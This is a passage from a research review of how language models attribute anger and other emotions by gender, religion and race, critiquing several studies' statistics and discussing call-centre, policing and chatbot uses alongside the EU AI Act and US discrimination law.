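For anger and sadness, the gender differences ran in the same direction in all five models, but their size varied widely. Llama 2 70B accounts for 43% of the total gap, and Mistral-7B had hardly any gap. Within the Llama 2 family, larger models had larger gaps. The paper reports that the direction was the same in every model, but this is not true of shame, which Llama 2 7B attributed more to women and Llama 2 13B more to men.

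The one-word format probably made the gaps between groups look larger than the differences in the models' underlying preferences. The models were set to give their most probable answer every time, so the counts show how often the top answer changed but not how strongly the model favoured it. Always predicting the most likely emotion can exaggerate a small difference between countries in the same way.

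When a model answered "anger" for a man, it also answered "anger" for a woman in 53% of cases. In the rest, it most often gave the woman's emotion as sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argue that this difference is substantive. An angry person thinks they have been wronged and may want to do something about it, whereas a sad person may feel helpless.

### What the respondents had felt

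For the event "When I had a serious argument with a dear person", Llama 2 7B answered "anger" as a man and "sadness" as a woman. The woman who had described this argument in the survey had reported anger.

To check whether this was typical, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues limited Llama 2 13B to the survey's seven emotions and compared its answers with what respondents had reported. With a male persona, the model identified 93% of the cases in which respondents had reported anger, but 49% of its anger answers were wrong. With a female persona, it identified only 49% of such cases, and 19% of its anger answers were wrong.

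Each emotion makes up about a seventh of the events in ISEAR, so these figures imply a false positive rate for anger of about 15% with the male persona and 2% with the female one. The false negative rates were 7% and 51%. The model therefore more often attributed anger to men who had not reported it, and more often missed anger that women had reported.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce stereotypes rather than men's and women's real experiences. The result supports this for Llama 2 13B, the model they tested, but that model had the second-largest gap of the five, and Mistral-7B's errors would probably have differed less by gender. As with nationality, the survey can't show whether men get angry more often than women in daily life, or whether a man would have been angry at an event that made a woman sad. But even if men are somewhat angrier on average, a model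 that misses half of the reported anger when it answers as a woman exaggerates the difference.

The models' explanations also relied on generalisations about men and women. For the event "When I was insulted by a man", Llama 2 13B answered "anger" when prompted to respond as a man and "hurt" when prompted to respond as a woman. Its explanation for "anger" was that men learn to value strength and dominance and may see an insult as a challenge to their masculinity.

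### A test that found no gender difference in anger

Herbert and colleagues, who found no significant gender difference in anger labels, gave models captions describing a person instead of assigning the models a persona. Each caption stated the person's gender, age, activity and location. The models could pick several of 26 emotions for each caption. The six models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, a DeepSeek chat model, Mistral-7B and the very small TinyLlama.

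The p-values for anger ranged from 0.38 to 0.97. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if gender had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Across all emotions and models, only 4 of 155 tests reached that level, and chance alone would produce about 8. The paper still describes three of the models as biased because each had a significant difference for at least one emotion, but with so many tests that conclusion isn't justified.

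The test could easily have missed a real difference, however, because it treated the two versions of each caption as unrelated. Suppose a model labelled 50 captions as angry when they were about men, but only 40 of those 50, and no others, when they were about women. If gender had no effect, all ten changes would go in the same direction only about once in 500 times. But a test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.3.

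Anger may also have been too rare in these captions to study. The researchers retrained Mistral-7B in two versions, one on captions about women and one on captions about men. On 1,000 captions with the gender removed, these versions produced only 20 and 17 anger labels. If the six original models used the label about as rarely, they could have labelled men angry almost twice as often as women without the difference being statistically significant. The overall gap in the persona study was about that size, so the two studies may not conflict.

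If they do, it isn't simply because one used a persona and the other described a person. In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, Kamruzzaman and colleagues also described the person, and their models still attributed more anger to men. Their prompts, like those of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, asked for a single emotion and included little about the person besides their group. A caption gives the model more information, and a model that can pick several emotions doesn't have to choose between anger and sadness.

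A stereotype in emotion attribution also doesn't have to produce the same error in emotion recognition. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports that classifiers tend to miss emotions that men express, which we would not expect if the classifiers simply labelled more of what men express as angry.

### Religion

There is much less evidence on religion, and little of it concerns anger. Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and others extended their persona method to religion in *Divine LLaMAs* (2024). According to Kamruzzaman and colleagues, it showed that language models also have emotion stereotypes about religious groups.

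In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B answer as observers of different religions and name the emotion in written scenarios. With a Hindu persona, the model often mislabelled negative emotions as "guilt". Some of these scenarios were about anger, so the mislabelling would reduce the number of anger labels.

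ISEAR recorded its respondents' religion as well as their gender, so researchers could compare a model's answers for a Hindu or Muslim persona with those of respondents of the same religion. The comparison would have the same limits as the one for gender, and small groups would make it less precise.

### Race in words and photographs

In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (November 2025), Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked four fairly small open models what a given person would feel in 2,100 events from ISEAR. The models were Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, Gemma 3 12B, LLaVA-13B and MiniCPM-V-8B. The prompt gave the person's race and gender in words, such as "Black female", showed a photograph, or did both. The 400 photographs showed people with neutral expressions, 100 from each of four self-identified racial groups. The researchers replaced the only two events in their original selection that mentioned race.

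With words alone, the models attributed anger to Black people 34,300 times and to Asian people 24,600 times. The design implies 2.52 million prompts for each race (two genders, 50 repeats, 2,100 events, four models and three wordings), so the models would have attributed anger in 1.4% of prompts about Black people and 1.0% of those about Asian people.

These shares seem too low, because the respondents had reported anger in one event out of seven. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It reports 24,800 answers of "shame" for Asian people from all four models together, but about 70,000 from Llama 3.2 alone. The ratio between the two groups, about 1.4, is more trustworthy than the shares, since a counting error that affected all groups equally would leave it unchanged.

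Almost every difference between races was statistically significant, but this means little because the researchers repeated each text prompt 50 times, to match the number of photographs, and counted every repeat as new evidence in their tests. Repeating a prompt mostly shows how consistent the model's answers are.

The models attributed anger to Black people more often than to White people, even though they answered fewer prompts about Black people. When prompted with words alone, they refused about 3.3% of the prompts about Black people and 1.3% of those about White people, so refusals don't explain the gap.

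When only a photograph showed the person's race, the gap was smaller, though the models still attributed the most anger to Black people and the second most to Latin people. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested whether the models could identify race from the photographs, since failing to do so might explain the smaller gap. The models were correct in 77% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the other three groups, they would shrink any gap by about 30%. The researchers conclude that the models can usually infer race from a face but mostly don't use it to choose an emotion unless the prompt also names it.

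This could explain why some tests of multimodal models on faces find no racial gap while tests with written labels find one. But the two kinds of test also differ because the photographs in this study showed neutral faces and the model had to judge the event.

The researchers also compared photographs of Black people with three different skin tones. The models attributed the most anger to those with the darkest skin and the least to those with the lightest, for both men and women. But each combination of skin tone and gender had only 16 photographs, so a few faces with low brows or tense jaws could have affected the result. As before, the significance tests counted thousands of answers about the same few faces. Changing the skin tone in each photograph would be a better test.

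The results also combine four models that did not all behave the same way. With words alone, Llama 3.2 linked Black people most with frustration, fear and anger. For Gemma 3, the paper instead highlights betrayal and fear.

One explanation from LLaVA brought race into an event that had nothing to do with it. A respondent had discovered that someone they knew well had been misunderstanding them for two years. LLaVA predicted that a Black man would feel anger, because he faces injustice and microaggressions every day and being misunderstood by someone close would add to them. Some Black men might agree, but the model had no information about the man except his race and gender, and its explanation relied on the assumption that his experience of racism would determine how he felt about a friend.

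### Black personas as observers

Okawa and colleagues studied race with personas that observe, as they did for religion. They had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words, without using the word. They then gave each scenario to Llama 3.1 405B, which completed a sentence in which the persona names the emotion in the situation. The researchers sorted the 135 words into six families (love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear) and checked whether the model's answer belonged to the same family as the word used to generate the scenario. Without a persona, the families matched 87.1% of the time.

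With a Black persona, the model read sadness as anger more often. The paper gives separate figures for low-income personas, which appear to be the share of the model's anger labels that were correct:

| Low-income persona | Anger labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| White man | 80.7% |
| White woman | 80.9% |
| Black man | 76.2% |
| Black woman | 75.3% |

The persona's race affects how Llama labels other people's emotions. For example, if Llama answers "anger" as a Black observer of a man sitting alone in his brother's empty flat after the funeral, the grieving man gets the false label, whatever his race. This is different from labelling Black people as angry, though the model may or may not also predict anger for the persona itself.

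The finding matters most to researchers who want to replace in-group annotators with personas. They might ask a model to label tweets "as a Black reader", hoping for fewer false anger labels on AAVE. If the pattern extends to tweets, the persona could instead add false anger labels to sad messages.

Okawa and colleagues then compared the model with 60 people recruited online, of whom 37 were White and 16 Black. The participants read one scenario for each of the 135 words and chose among the six families. The Black participants tended to read fear as anger, and so did the model with a Black persona. Women and female personas more often read anger as fear. The researchers report that these tendencies were stronger in the participants than in the model.

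This suggests that the personas may reflect real differences between readers, but the evidence is weak. Sixteen people can't represent Black Americans, and only 17 of the 135 words belonged to the fear family. The comparison also concerns fear read as anger, whereas the model's main error was reading sadness as anger.

The scoring is also a problem, because an answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion GPT-4o had been writing about, and no person had to agree that the scenario conveyed it. For example, a scenario about fear might involve a landlord threatening a tenant. A reader might reasonably answer "anger" because the threat is unjust, but that answer would be marked wrong.

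### Twelve personas and 600 headlines

In the newest study, *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) tested how models react when given a persona. They used four small, low-cost models: GPT-5.4 mini, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5. They told each model to pretend to be, for example, a 25-year-old Black man. The 12 personas combined three races, two genders and two ages.

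Each persona reacted to 300 false and 300 true headlines that fact-checkers had rated. Each headline appeared in two separate conversations, once without a verdict and once with a label confirming it as true or false. Each time, the model rated the persona's reaction on six scales covering mood, anger, fear, confidence, sense of control and mental state. The options on the anger scale were "calm", "neutral" and "angry".

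Because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, AlDahoul and colleagues ran each prompt six times, with the options in every possible order, and kept a rating only if at least four of the six answers agreed.

The models reacted more negatively as Black personas than as White ones in 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons. Another eight showed no significant difference, and four varied too little to interpret. One of the false headlines claimed that a retired MI5 agent had confessed on his deathbed to killing Princess Diana. Even after the story was labelled false, GPT-5.4 mini gave more negative ratings as a 25-year-old Black man than as a White man of the same age.

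Only 16 of these 84 comparisons were about anger, one for each model in each of the four conditions. At most 14 of the 16 were significant, and in every significant one the Black personas were less calm than the White ones.

The researchers report each gap as an odds ratio, where a value below 1 means that the Black personas had lower odds of a calmer rating. The largest gaps for anger came after the label "confirmed false", with odds ratios of 0.094 for Nemotron and 0.144 for GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows how often a model would rate Black personas as calm if it rated White personas as calm for 80% of the headlines, which is odds of 4 to 1.

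| Odds ratio | Black personas rated calm |
|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 80% |
| 0.61 (median for all scales, headlines labelled true) | 71% |
| 0.144 (GPT-5.4 mini, anger) | 37% |
| 0.094 (Nemotron, anger) | 27% |

The gaps in the two anger results are therefore much larger than the typical gap. An odds ratio also doesn't show how many of the other ratings were "angry", because it also falls when ratings shift from "calm" to "neutral".

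Claude was the main exception. After the label "confirmed false", it gave Black personas better ratings than White ones for mood and sense of control, which are the 2 exceptions among the 84. It did the same for Asian, female and older personas. Its anger ratings were nearly identical across personas, so the researchers could not estimate a gap. For headlines labelled true, its gap in anger was also not significant. Claude's results after the false label may be partly due to the scale, because differences cannot show when almost every persona is rated "calm", and a scale with finer steps might reveal them.

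The Black personas were also more fearful, more confused and more exhausted, so the models seem to associate them with distress in general, not just anger. Asian personas also mostly got more negative ratings than White ones, although in *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* the models attributed much less anger to Asian people than to Black people.

The results for gender also differ from those of the 2024 persona study. For false headlines without a label, GPT-5.4 mini rated female personas as angrier than male ones, while Nemotron did the reverse. The difference between the studies may be partly due to the use of separate scales for each emotion, which let a model rate a woman as both fearful and angry. A model that has to choose one word may choose fear or sadness instead of anger. The association between men and anger may therefore depend on how the question is asked as well as on the model.

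All four models were tested with only one wording of the prompt, and with step-by-step reasoning turned off where possible. The 84 comparisons reuse the same headlines and overlap in what they measure, so they are not 84 independent pieces of evidence.

### Stereotype or realistic simulation

Different reactions from different personas aren't necessarily stereotypes, because people's lives differ by race and gender and a model that simulated them well might have to reflect that. For example, a Black American may have good reason to react more strongly than a White one to a headline about a police shooting.

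AlDahoul and colleagues tested this explanation for their own results. If the models were simulating concern about particular issues, the gap should be concentrated in headlines about those issues. Two of the researchers, who did not know which of the 600 headlines were true, identified 42 that concerned race, immigration or policing. On the remaining 558, the models still reacted significantly more negatively as Black personas in 80 of 92 comparisons. The median odds ratio was 0.59 on these headlines and 0.61 on the other 42.

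This is good evidence that the gap doesn't depend on the topic. The estimates for three of the models suggested a somewhat larger gap on race-related news, and forty-two headlines are too few to rule that out. But such an effect could not explain why the gap was just as large for headlines about other subjects.

The topic check doesn't rule out every kind of realistic simulation, though. LLaVA's explanation about microaggressions suggests that discrimination may make people more easily angered by everything. A model that simulated this accurately would also show a gap on headlines unrelated to race. To test this, researchers would need to show the same headlines to many Black and White people and compare their ratings with the models'. AlDahoul and colleagues did not collect human ratings, and Okawa and colleagues' 16 Black participants judged scenarios, not their own reactions. ISEAR can't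 provide the comparison either, since the demographic details that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues list for its respondents are gender, religion and country, not race.

Differences between the models are a stronger argument against the idea that they simulate people realistically. The label "confirmed false" widened the gap between Black and White personas on most scales for GPT-5.4 mini, but narrowed or reversed it for Claude. Models in the 2024 study also differed on gender. Llama 2 70B was five times as likely to answer "anger" for a man as for a woman, while Mistral-7B was only 1.2 times as likely. These results can't all match real people, and the studies don't show which, if any, do.

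In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, the word "Black" produced a larger gap in the anger that models attributed than a photograph of a Black person did. People's experience of racism doesn't explain this difference, because it doesn't depend on whether a prompt names their race or shows their face. The models' errors in recognising race could explain some of it, but an association with the word itself is at least as likely.

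The evidence that language models stereotype emotions is strongest for gender, because one model's errors, measured against respondents' own reports, ran in opposite directions for men and women. Several models also associate Black people with more anger and distress in situations unrelated to race. It is less clear how far this departs from real differences, because researchers haven't measured those differences with the same questions.

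How much that matters depends on what the model is used for. A researcher who uses personas to predict survey results needs the model to reproduce any real differences between groups, including differences in anger. But a person's group is a poor guide to what that person feels, even when the average difference is real. The woman who argued with someone dear to her was angry, so a model that guessed "sadness" because women are more often sad would have been wrong.

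## Where anger labels are used, what errors cost and what the law says

A false anger label does the most damage when someone acts on it. In 2025 and 2026, the best evidence of people acting on emotion software comes from call centres. For hiring, schools and policing, the public evidence is mostly vendors' claims, patents and regulators' hypothetical examples, so it's hard to tell how often people in those fields rely on anger labels.

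### Call centres

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) describes a November 2025 survey of more than 700 UK call-centre workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. Supervisors used to judge agents from a sample of calls, but the software covers every call.

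The researchers also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who reported that sentiment scores could change workers' variable pay by up to 40%. Some workers had seen unexplained drops in their scores since the software arrived. Managers and developers usually told staff that the software analysed only the technical content of a conversation, but many representatives suspected that it also reacted to tone or accent. Workers can't check this because they can't see the scoring criteria.

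A sentiment score isn't an anger label, and a low one may reflect an unhappy customer rather than an irritable agent. *Major Themes and Findings*, from the US non-profit Partnership on AI, describes software in India that is closer to anger detection. Customer service agents said it monitors tone of voice, volume and keywords to assess emotion, and shows them alerts during the call. Its makers market it for performance assessment as well as coaching.

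Other systems score calls without any reported emotion label. Co-op Legal Services, which advises customers on wills and probate, uses software powered by OpenAI to grade calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). Managers get pass-or-fail scores for each call. The company says the software is a support tool that doesn't make decisions, and that reviewing every conversation helps it coach staff better.

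In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to recognise emotions in the voices of its customers and employees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and stressed that employees were in a weak position to object.

These sources show that companies use such software and that workers believe it affects their pay. None compares false anger labels by race, dialect or accent. The US Government Accountability Office warned in *Digital Surveillance* (2025) that flawed monitoring tools could lead to poor evaluations, lower pay, discipline or dismissal. It based this warning on studies and interviews about workplace surveillance in general, including keystroke tracking and wearable sensors as well as emotion detection.

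### Hiring, schools and policing

Rhue wrote in 2018 that some organisations asked job applicants to record answers on video and then analysed their faces. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) has since reported strong growth in the use of AI for recruitment, including video interviews by "virtual recruiters", in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). But a virtual recruiter can assess what applicants say without labelling their emotions.

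Vendors' descriptions aren't a reliable guide to what their products can do. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) lists HireVue, Cognisess, Emotiv and Cogito among companies that have developed tools for reading employees' emotional or mental states, but adds that it would be more accurate to say they claim they can do this. Patents are even weaker evidence, because a company may patent an idea and never build it. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that patent records show interest in workers' emotions at Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta.

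For schools and police forces, the clearest descriptions are examples the European Commission uses to explain the law. In one, a system infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent. In another, police body cameras analyse a person's face, posture and walk, then flag an "aggressive posture". The Commission doesn't name a school or police force that uses either system.

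An officer who gets an "aggressive" alert about a calm man may approach him with a hand on a weapon, and the man's alarm could then seem to confirm the alert. Amnesty International (2025) argues that repressive governments use emotion recognition to monitor and criminalise marginalised communities, and cites Rhue's audit as evidence of racial bias. That audit tested portraits of basketball players, though, so it doesn't show how often body cameras would make the same mistake.

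The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, files Rhue's audit under an incident about unequal performance by race. That entry records a disparity found in a test. There seems to be no public case linking a racially biased anger label to a particular person's lost job, arrest or school punishment. Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because applicants rarely learn why an employer rejected them, and a worker who sees a low score can't tell how a colleague with a different accent would have scored on the same call.

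### Chatbots and social-media research

Companion and mental-health chatbots respond to emotion in what people write, which some vendors promote as making them more empathetic. Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties* reports that the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), counted these chatbots among the growing uses of emotion recognition, along with voice analysis on customer service lines and smartwatches that measure stress. For an earlier report, the AP tested chatbot apps for friendship or mental health and found them generally unreliable and risky in a crisis.

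The authority tested the apps' general behaviour and did not compare errors across dialects. One plausible harm is that a chatbot misclassifies a grieving AAVE speaker's message as hostile and replies with advice on controlling anger.

Social media research that uses anger labels can mislead people who make decisions about whole neighbourhoods, even if the researchers decide nothing about individual users. Suppose a researcher runs SpanEmo on calm tweets from two neighbourhoods, and 30% of the tweets in the first are high in AAVE features, compared with 5% in the second. With the false positive rates that Dorn and colleagues measured (60% for tweets high in AAVE features and 25% for others), the model would label about 36% of the calm tweets angry in the first neighbourhood and 27% in the second. Collecting millions more tweets would make both figures more precise without closing the gap.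 A city that used these figures to decide where to send police or mediators would be responding partly to dialect.

### How repeated labels multiply an error

Organisations often combine many labels before they act. A call centre might ignore a single call labelled angry but alert a manager when the software labels at least 3 of an agent's last 10 calls angry. This protects agents from occasional mistakes, but it can also turn a modest gap in error rates between groups into a large gap in false alerts.

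Suppose all ten calls are calm, and the software mislabels each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of exactly *k* false labels is

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* calls out of ten. For *p* = 5%, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 false labels are 59.9%, 31.5% and 7.5%. The remaining 1.2% is the probability of at least 3, and so of a false alert. For *p* = 10%, it is 7.0%. Among 1,000 calm agents in each group, about 12 in the first and 70 in the second would get an alert.

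The next table shows how the gap depends on the number of labels needed.

| Anger labels needed in 10 calm calls | Alerts at a 5% error rate | Alerts at a 10% error rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 26.4% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 7.0% | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 12.4 |

If a manager raised the threshold from 3 labels to 4, most of the agents in both groups would be spared false alerts, but an even larger share of the remaining false alerts would go to the second group. The effect grows with the difference in error rates. If a system made mistakes on 7% of one group's calm messages and 21% of another's, roughly the rates for GPT-4o-mini on tweets, the 3-in-10 rule would produce false alerts for 2.8% of people in the first group and 35% in the second.

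The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. Someone whose ordinary voice has features that the software treats as signs of anger will be mislabelled repeatedly. In the extreme case, the software would mislabel every calm call from one agent in twenty in the first group and one in ten in the second, and no calls from anyone else. The average error rates would still be 5% and 10%, but alerts would go to 5% and 10% of agents, so the ratio would fall back to 2. The same people would get an alert every time, which is probably worse for them than occasional false alarms spread over the whole group.

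### Why a human reviewer may miss the bias

Many employers promise that a person will check the software's output. In some of the call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, agents can ask a manager to review a low score, while in others this is difficult. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge it, although that doesn't show whether reviews made the scores more accurate. Many managers seemed to understand little about how the scores worked.

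Three experiments by Chen, Sundar and Jang suggest that people easily overlook racial bias in emotion software even when they can see its cause. The researchers built 12 versions of a prototype that recognised facial expressions, showed 769 participants examples of its training images, and asked whether the system treated all racial groups equally. Neuroscience News covered their *Media Psychology* paper, *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, in *People Miss Racial Bias Hidden Inside AI Emotion Recognition*.

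In the first experiment, most of the happy faces were white and most of the sad ones were Black. A model trained on such images could learn to use race as a clue to emotion. In the second, some participants saw only white faces in both categories. The third recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five sets of images:

- happy white faces and sad Black faces
- happy Black faces and sad white faces
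- only white faces
- only Black faces
- a set in which race and emotion were unrelated

Most participants in all three experiments noticed no bias. Black participants were more likely to notice it than white participants, mainly when all the unhappy faces were Black. People were much more likely to call the system biased after seeing it misread Black faces but read white faces correctly, and they then paid little attention to the training images.

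The participants were members of the public, and the emotions were happiness and sadness, so trained reviewers looking for false anger labels might do better. But reviewers usually have less to compare. The participants could see faces from both groups side by side, whereas a manager who opens a flagged call hears only that agent, not the equally brisk calls from other agents that the software didn't flag. Even a manager who judged every flagged call correctly could therefore clear many agents without realising that most of them came from one group.

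Reviewers may also defer to the label, as participants in Rhue's later experiment did even after being warned that the scores were unfair. Review narrows the relative gap only if reviewers catch a larger share of the errors in the worse-affected group. If managers overturned half of each group's false alerts under the 3-in-10 rule, the rates would fall to about 0.6% and 3.5%, and the second group would still get six times as many.

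### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. It includes facial images, voice, gestures, heartbeat and typing rhythm.

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety purposes. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* confirms. In its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which give many examples, the European Commission cited doubts about the science, differences in how cultures express emotion, and the risk of discrimination. It also argued that workers and students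 are especially vulnerable because employers and schools have power over them.

The table shows how the Commission applies this ban to uses related to anger or similar states.

| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger through webcams or voice | Yes |
| An employee uses such a system for personal training, and the results can't affect their job | No |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger through voice | No |
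| An employer reads applicants' emotions during recruitment | Yes |
| A school uses a system to infer students' interest and attention | Yes |
| A supermarket uses cameras to spot suspicious customers | No, if it doesn't track employees and has safeguards |
| A stadium checks a crowd for angry faces | Normally no |

The Commission counts finding an "angry attitude" as inferring an emotion, so renaming the emotion doesn't avoid the rule. For example, an employer may not use the absence of a smile to conclude that an employee is angry with customers. Detecting a frown or a raised voice doesn't count by itself, and a broadcaster may measure how often its presenters smile.

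The Commission also reads the exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. An employer can't use the medical exception to monitor stress or burnout in general, but could measure stress if it created a specific danger, such as for someone operating dangerous machinery. Even then, the employer couldn't use the results to judge the worker's performance.

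Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act doesn't settle whether the ban covers a program that can infer emotions but is mainly used for something else, such as transcribing meetings. The ban also mentions only emotions, while the definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions. An employer might therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover software that predicts who is about to resign, because it detects an intention, although Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban could cover it. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, so courts may interpret the ban differently.

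### Duties that start in December 2027

Emotion recognition from biometric data is legal in most other settings, but the Act classifies it as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems must assign that oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These organisations must also tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them.

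The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list several high-risk uses that involve anger. Besides the police body cameras, they include cameras used at a concert to send more security staff where the audience is turning aggressive, and a call-centre system that passes angry customers to a human agent. Measuring video-game players' frustration to improve a game would also count as high-risk, although a mistake there would usually do the player no harm.

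The draft may conflict with the earlier guidelines on crowds. In 2025 the Commission wrote that a system could judge the general noise and mood at an event without inferring any individual's emotions. The concert system in the 2026 draft also aims to judge an audience's mood, but it screens individual faces, voices and movements. Whether the high-risk duties apply could therefore depend on whether a product analyses individuals, even if security staff see only a coloured map. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

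The EU postponed the main high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for emotion recognition and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The ban already protects workers and students, but until then people in a concert crowd or on a customer service line have to rely mostly on data protection, consumer and discrimination law.

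The same amendment may make racial gaps easier to find. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. An auditor comparing false anger labels by race has to know people's race, which European data protection law treats as sensitive information.

### Written messages fall outside the ban

The Commission gives the example of an AI system that infers emotion from written text to define the tone of an article. The ban doesn't cover this system because it doesn't use biometric data. The high-risk category for emotion recognition uses the same definition, so it doesn't cover the system either. A company that inferred its employees' emotions from the way they typed would be breaking the law, but the ban wouldn't stop it from inferring them from the words alone.

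The definition therefore excludes text, where researchers have measured false anger labels on AAVE most directly. It covers voices, but researchers have hardly measured these errors in speech.

The boundary is harder to draw when a system turns a phone call into text before judging its emotion, as many do. A developer could argue that the emotion label comes only from the words, while a worker could reply that the system needed a recording of their voice to get them. The Commission's example of a written article doesn't resolve this. If the developer's argument succeeded, a call centre could legally label its agents angry by analysing transcripts, but not by analysing the sound of their voices.

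Other rules fill part of the gap. The Act separately classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit people or evaluate their performance, whether or not the systems use biometric data. Software that scored agents' written chats for anger would fall under the high-risk rules from December 2027, but the employer could still use it. The EU's directive on platform work goes further for couriers, drivers and others who get jobs through an app. It bans platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about these workers' emotional or psychological state, whether biometric or not. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

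Customers, patients and social media users have less protection. According to the Commission's 2026 draft, text-based AI companions aren't specifically classified as high-risk, though one that read emotions from a voice or video call could be. A companion that misread a typed message in AAVE as angry would probably fall outside both the ban and the high-risk rules for emotion recognition.

### The case for permitted uses

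The Commission argues that emotion recognition has benefits in some settings, particularly safety and medical care. It would allow an employer or school to use the technology to help autistic people understand others' emotions, or to improve accessibility for blind or deaf people. These users choose the help and can ignore a label that seems wrong.

There is also a reasonable argument for detecting customers' anger. If an automated phone system transfers callers to a person when it detects anger, a caller falsely labelled angry may benefit by reaching someone sooner. Missed anger would be the more harmful error. Listeners in Weissler and Boland's experiment recognised anger less often in the Black speaker's voice than in the white speaker's. If software did the same, angry Black callers would be stuck in the automated system for longer. A company that checked only for false anger labels wouldn't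 find this problem.

The same label becomes much riskier when a company uses it to decide that a caller is abusive and end the call, or when a stadium uses it to send guards. So it makes sense for the law to depend on the setting, as the AI Act does. But the Act's categories are only a rough guide to how much harm an error can do, since it puts both the gaming company and the police force in the high-risk group.

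Employers also have a fair point that the old system of supervision was flawed. A supervisor who listens to five of an agent's 500 calls may pick an unrepresentative sample, and may be prejudiced. Software can apply the same criteria to all 500. But if it misreads the agent's accent, it can do so on every call, and a change of supervisor won't correct the error.

Rights groups and some regulators consider the permitted uses too broad. Amnesty International asked the Dutch authorities to prohibit emotion recognition wherever it affects human rights. While the Act was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies called for a general ban with exceptions for certain health and research uses. The Dutch privacy regulator has since called the technology "dubious and risky", according to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is 'risky,' Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025), but asked for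 strict regulation.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain has no equivalent ban. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations that emotion analysis was immature and could discriminate against people. Stephen Bonner, then a deputy commissioner, said the office had yet to see any emotion AI that met data protection requirements. Three years later, Pannini and Benassi found that most of the telecoms and finance jobs they surveyed involved constant recording, typically with sentiment analysis. If that software infers agents' emotions from their voices, an employer in Ireland couldn't legally use it to track staff.

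The United States has no general federal law on emotion recognition, so a worker would usually have to rely on discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, among other characteristics, and allows two kinds of claim. In a disparate treatment claim, the worker argues that the employer treated people differently because of their race. In a disparate impact claim, the worker doesn't have to prove intent, only that a practice disproportionately harms a racial group. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If it does, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

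A biased anger label fits the second kind of claim better, because an employer may not know that the software treats groups differently. Title VII doesn't list dialect as a protected characteristic, but under this kind of claim a worker could argue that a penalty for AAVE falls mainly on Black employees. To prove it, the worker would need the scores of many colleagues, which employers don't normally share.

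Federal agencies have also become less likely to bring such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate impact low priority in enforcement, although workers can still sue under the statute. Hansen, a reporter for the news site MeriTalk, reports that agencies removed from their websites guidance on discrimination against workers with disabilities. The public's responses to a 2023 White House inquiry about workplace surveillance had also disappeared by July 2025.

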